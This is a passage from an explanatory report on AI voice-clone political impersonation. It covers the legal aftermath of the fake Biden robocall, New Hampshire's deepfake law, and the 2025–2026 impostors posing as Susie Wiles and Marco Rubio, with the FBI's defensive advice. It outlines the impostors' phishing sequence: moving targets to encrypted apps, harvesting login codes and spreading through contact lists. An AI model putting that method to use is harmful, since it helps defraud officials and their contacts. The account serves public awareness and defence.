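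The Voting Rights Act claim seems to be the only one Kramer might have won. He could have argued, as he told the jury, that he meant to warn people and not to frighten them, and added that a misleading hint about November is not a threat. Even if he had won on that point, he would probably still have owed the three voters $7,500 each.

### A weak precedent

The default judgment against Kramer does not bind other judges, because it came from a federal district court, and he gave up his right to have an appeals court review it by failing to object. The League of Women Voters' legal director, Caren Short, therefore overstated its effect when she said in a League statement that the ruling "establishes a critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections".

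Saint-Marc also left open the most important legal question, whether private people can sue under Section 11(b) or only the government can. The section does not specify, and courts disagree. A federal court in Washington State decided in 2023 that private people can sue, while one in Alabama decided in 2025 that they cannot. The US Justice Department supported the League's right to sue, but Saint-Marc assumed it "without deciding" because no defendant was left to argue the point, so a future defendant can still raise it.

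McAuliffe's ruling of March 2025 is more useful to future plaintiffs because he had heard opposing lawyers and explained at length why a fake call might count as intimidation even if its recipients were not fooled. But he decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. Other courts may also prefer the argument in the Coolidge Reagan Foundation's *Response in opposition to plaintiffs' objections* (2024) that Congress wrote section 11(b) to stop racist political violence and that the plaintiffs were turning it against political expression.

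Both rulings also depend little on AI. The federal court in New York had reached similar conclusions about Wohl's robocalls, which did not use a cloned voice.

### The later law on AI in political advertising

Kramer told the jury that his call had probably led several states to regulate AI. Half of US states had passed laws on deepfakes in political campaigns by the time of his trial, according to the watchdog group Public Citizen, cited in the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025). New Hampshire passed its own law in 2024, after the robocall. The law requires political advertisers to disclose AI-generated content within 90 days of an election, New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported.

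Most of the law fits Kramer's call. The New Hampshire General Court's *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes* defines synthetic media to include realistic but false audio of a person's speech. The call went out two days before an election and carried no disclaimer.

Biden, however, was not on the ballot. The law firm Orrick's *New Hampshire* summarises the ban as covering deepfakes of a "candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot". If a candidate has to be on the ballot to count, someone who repeated Kramer's call in the same circumstances could escape the new law with much the same argument that Reid made about the old one. A court might decide that a write-in candidate qualifies, but the wording is unclear. A deepfake of a candidate whose name was printed on the ballot would be a much clearer case.

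The law lets candidates and election officials sue over deepfakes of themselves. People who receive the calls would probably still have to rely on the older robocall laws under which Fieseher, Marashio and Gingrich won damages.

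## How did impostors pose as Susie Wiles, Marco Rubio and other officials?

The people who posed as Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio in 2025 picked targets who might hear from a senior official and tried to draw them into private conversations, whereas Kramer sent one recording to thousands of voters. Nobody has publicly identified these impostors, so no trial or lawsuit has tested what officials and newspapers have said about them.

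### The method in the FBI's warnings

The FBI warned on 15 May 2025 that unknown people had been impersonating senior US officials since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials or their contacts. The FBI called the techniques smishing, which is phishing (tricking people into giving up information or access) by text message, and vishing, which is phishing by voice message, sometimes in an AI-generated voice. A recorded message is safer for an impostor than a live call because the target can't interrupt it with a question.

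A second warning, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), followed on 19 December and set out the usual sequence:

1. The impostor sends a text or an AI-generated voice message in an official's name, and briefly discusses something the target knows well.
2. Almost immediately, the impostor suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app such as Signal, WhatsApp or Telegram.
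3. There the impostor builds up trust. They may ask about trade or security negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or tell the target that a company is considering them for its board.
4. They ask for something, such as a login code, a copy of a passport, a transfer to an overseas bank or an introduction to someone the target knows.

In May the FBI had described a slightly different method, in which the impostor sent a link that supposedly led to the new app. Such links can install harmful software or open a fake page that collects passwords. The December version relied on a login code, so it required neither harmful software nor a fake page. Many services send a short code to an account's owner to confirm that a new device belongs to them, so an owner who shares the code gives the impostor's device access to the account. The FBI said the impostors used such codes to copy the target's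 contact list.

An impostor can then use one stolen contact list to find the next targets. Suppose a governor gives an impostor a code that unlocks the private numbers of senators, donors and staff. The impostor can write to all of them in the governor's name, and anyone who hands over another code gives the impostor another list. The impostor can also reach new targets without hacking if the governor introduces them, because the governor's friends have less reason to doubt someone the governor has vouched for.

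In its December warning, the FBI also moved the start of the activity from April 2025 back to at least 2023, without explaining why. Wiles and Rubio took up their posts in January 2025, so either a group already impersonating officials turned to the new administration, or the FBI had grouped together similar schemes by different people. If the earlier date applies to the AI voice messages as well as the texts, the voice messages began before the fake Biden call.

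### The Wiles case

The FBI did not name Wiles or Rubio in either warning. The Wall Street Journal reported the Wiles case on 29 May 2025, two weeks after the first warning, relying largely on unnamed sources. According to Fox News's summary of the Journal's report, senators, governors, business executives and others had received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Wiles. The impostor asked one legislator for a list of people Trump could pardon, and in one instance asked for a cash transfer.

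Some recipients at first thought the texts were official requests. They grew suspicious when the impostor asked for money, or asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer. The messages were often ungrammatical and more formal than her usual style, and they did not come from her number. None of the reported clues involved the sound of the voice.

Few people would discuss the case on the record. Trump told reporters that "they breached the phone; they tried to impersonate her", according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. FBI director Kash Patel issued a general statement about keeping officials' communications secure. A White House official confirmed the investigation anonymously.

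The published evidence that someone broke into Wiles's phone is indirect, though Trump sounded certain of it. Wiles reportedly told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone. According to a senior White House official in 2025, she reasoned that the impostor had contacted only high-profile people who were on her list (Ronald 2026, *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone*). That fits a stolen list, but anyone posing as Wiles would want to reach high-profile people, and she knows many of them. The impostor needed their private numbers, so a theft of some kind is likely, but the numbers could have come from an online account or another person's phone.

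The evidence that the impostor used AI is also second-hand. According to anonymous sources, people who took some of the calls said the voice sounded like Wiles, and government officials believed the impostor had used AI to mimic her. No recording of the Wiles calls appears to be public, whereas outside specialists could analyse the fake Biden call because voters had it on their answering machines.

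It is also unclear how much the impostor obtained from the recipients. The official Ronald cites said that many of them were sceptical. There appears to be no public report that anyone sent money or supplied names for pardons.

Krebs on Security (2025), a cybersecurity news site, concluded that the impostors seemed to want money and were not particularly sophisticated. The cash request supports this. The request for a list of pardon candidates is harder to explain as a simple scam, though someone could have used the list to sell false promises of help to the people on it.

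### The Rubio case

The Rubio case rests on firmer evidence, because several news organisations saw the same State Department cable, sent to all US embassies and consulates and dated 3 July 2025. According to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, someone created a Signal account in mid-June with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used it to contact at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress.

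The impostor left voicemails for at least two of the five and sent one person a text inviting them to talk on Signal. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* gives the same account. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) describes the member of Congress as a senator, which is more specific than the other reports but consistent with them.

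The department thought the impostor was probably trying to get "access to information or accounts" with AI-generated text and voice messages. This is stronger evidence of AI use than anything in the Wiles case because it comes from an official document, but the passages reporters quoted don't explain how the department knew. Officials would not discuss the messages' contents or name the targets, according to The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*.

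The claim that nobody fell for the hoaxes has weaker support because it comes from one unnamed official, who told Lee that they had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The official may well be right, but the department would have to rely on the targets to report what they had given away, and a foreign minister might be reluctant to do so.

In its cable, the State Department said it saw no direct threat to its own systems, but warned that information it had shared with others could leak if an impostor fooled them. It told embassies and consulates to alert their outside contacts and report anything suspicious, according to eWeek's *Fake Marco Rubio, Real Security Threat*.

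### Why the account looked official

Signal users choose their own display names. Signal checks that a new user controls a phone number, but not that the name on the profile is theirs. The impostor could therefore use a name that looked like a government email address without having access to government email. The Nightly pointed out that the address was not Rubio's real one.

STIR/SHAKEN, the system phone companies use to sign calls, does not help here either. Signal calls travel over the internet rather than the telephone network, so no phone company signs them or checks for a signature. The system also covers only voice calls, so it would not catch an impostor who starts with an ordinary text message and then moves to an app.

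An invitation from Rubio to use Signal would hardly have seemed strange. In March 2025, a journalist had revealed that Rubio and other senior officials were in a Signal group that discussed plans for strikes in Yemen. Someone had added the journalist to the group by mistake.

### The British prime minister's exchange

A year later, in August 2026, Politico reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had exchanged messages with someone posing as Wiles. An unnamed British official said that Burnham had believed he was writing to Wiles but quickly grew suspicious and reported the exchange, according to The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026).

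Burnham then confirmed the exchange himself, unlike most targets in the 2025 cases, who have stayed anonymous. In STV News' *Burnham says he is not embarrassed about exchange with Trump aide impersonator*, he called the exchange "minimal" and "of zero consequence". His account naturally favours him, and nobody has published the messages.

Reports disagree about when the exchange began. Politico's source said it began after Burnham took office on 20 July, according to NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*, but The Spectator Australia's *It's no surprise that Andy Burnham was duped* (2026) reports that it began earlier and continued after he took office. The second account would be more awkward for Burnham because it implies that he took longer to notice the impersonation.

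No spoken conversation seems to have taken place, so there is no sign of a cloned voice. This brief success, the best documented by any of these impostors, apparently needed only text. A White House official said the incident did not involve hacking of Wiles's devices. If so, the impostor got Burnham's number some other way. Someone had recently leaked several British ministers' phone numbers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Burnham insists 'zero consequence' from falling for Susie Wiles impersonator* (2026), but nobody has shown a connection.

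### Who was responsible?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an arrest, a criminal charge or an official attribution in any of the three cases.

In the Wiles case, FBI officials told the White House they did not think another country was involved, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. In the Rubio case, the Washington Post reported that US authorities did not know who was behind the attempts, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Marco Rubio Impostor is Using AI Voice To Call High-Level Officials*. When reporters asked Burnham what anyone had done to find his impostor, he said only that "the correct action" had been taken in both countries.

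The State Department noted that the Rubio messages resembled the impersonations the FBI was investigating in May. This is weak evidence that the same people were responsible, because a copycat could also have sent the Rubio messages. The method takes little skill, Rubio's public speeches provide plenty of material for cloning his voice, and newspapers had described the Wiles scheme about two weeks before the fake Rubio account appeared.

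The US government has blamed Russia for other phishing campaigns that are easy to confuse with these cases. *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes Russian intelligence officers who target officials, journalists and military personnel on messaging apps. They too ask for verification codes, as well as the recovery keys that unlock a person's saved messages. But they pose as the app's support service, not as a cabinet member or chief of staff, and the two agencies don't link them to the Wiles or Rubio impostors.

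The Rubio cable also described a phishing campaign against personal Gmail accounts. Technology companies had attributed that campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but CBS News reported that it was unrelated to the Rubio impersonation. Russia could be behind one of the impersonations, but nobody has published evidence that it is.

### Can people hear the difference?

The FBI advises people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, but admits that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, includes a test in which participants heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, participants thought it was the same person about 80% of the time.

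In another part of the study, participants heard one recording and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A senator who talks to Wiles every week might be better at spotting a fake of her voice than participants who were listening to strangers. But the participants knew that some of the voices were fake, while someone playing a voicemail doesn't know to expect one. An impostor also needs to fool only a few people, so the method could work even if listeners caught most of the fakes.

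Clues in the writing are more useful, as the Wiles case showed, but they may not last. A language model can easily fix broken grammar and the wrong level of formality. An impostor who has read a target's old messages could also copy the official's style.

### Defences that do not depend on spotting a fake

The FBI's best advice is to find the official's number independently and call it. This works however good the fake voice is, because the impostor doesn't control who answers the official's real phone. The messages in the Wiles case came from a different number, so calling her usual one would probably have exposed the impostor. Ministers who don't have a colleague's number can check through an embassy. Britain's embassy in Washington raised the Burnham messages with the White House, but only after Burnham had become suspicious.

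People hesitate to bother a powerful official by calling back to check that a request is real, because the call might seem distrustful. Impostors who invoke the president's business benefit from this hesitation. The check has to be a call, since an impostor who has taken over the official's real messaging account could answer a text.

The FBI suggests agreeing on a secret word with family members, which makes sense because the impostors have also targeted officials' relatives. A secret word is less practical for a politician's other contacts. Wiles could hardly agree on a separate word with every senator and executive she knows, and a single word for all of them would soon stop being secret. Anyone who texts the word also risks revealing it to anyone who later breaks into the account.

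Refusing to share login codes is the simplest rule, because people don't have to judge who is asking. No chief of staff or secretary of state needs a code for someone else's account. The rule would protect the target's contacts and so help stop the scheme from spreading, but it would not stop someone from sending money to an impostor or discussing a trade negotiation with one.

### Wyden's complaint about the FBI

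Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, thought the FBI was giving Congress much too little help. In mid-June 2025, after the Wiles story, FBI agents briefed more than 140 Senate staff on how to secure their phones. According to Krebs on Security, Wyden wrote to Patel on 30 June that the advice was largely basic: avoiding suspicious links and public wifi, turning off Bluetooth, updating the phone and restarting it regularly.

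Wyden's main worry was spyware, some of which can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. He wanted FBI briefings to cover four further measures, as Cybersecurity Dive reported:

- turning on the anti-spyware modes built into Apple and Android phones
- blocking advertisements, which can carry harmful software
- switching off the advertising ID that helps companies track a phone
- opting out of data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information

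Wyden acknowledged that the FBI had recommended each of these at some point, but he wanted its advice to be more complete and more urgent.

Wyden's criticism is fair, but it mostly concerns the security of officials' phones and data, not impersonation itself. An anti-spyware mode would not have helped a foreign minister recognize that the voice on Signal wasn't Rubio's. Wyden's measures could help earlier, by making it harder to steal an official's contacts or buy their phone number. That would matter in the Wiles case if someone used spyware to get into her phone, but nobody has established that.

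The FBI does not appear to have publicly replied to Wyden. Its December warning, nearly six months after his letter, repeated most of the advice from May and included none of his four measures.
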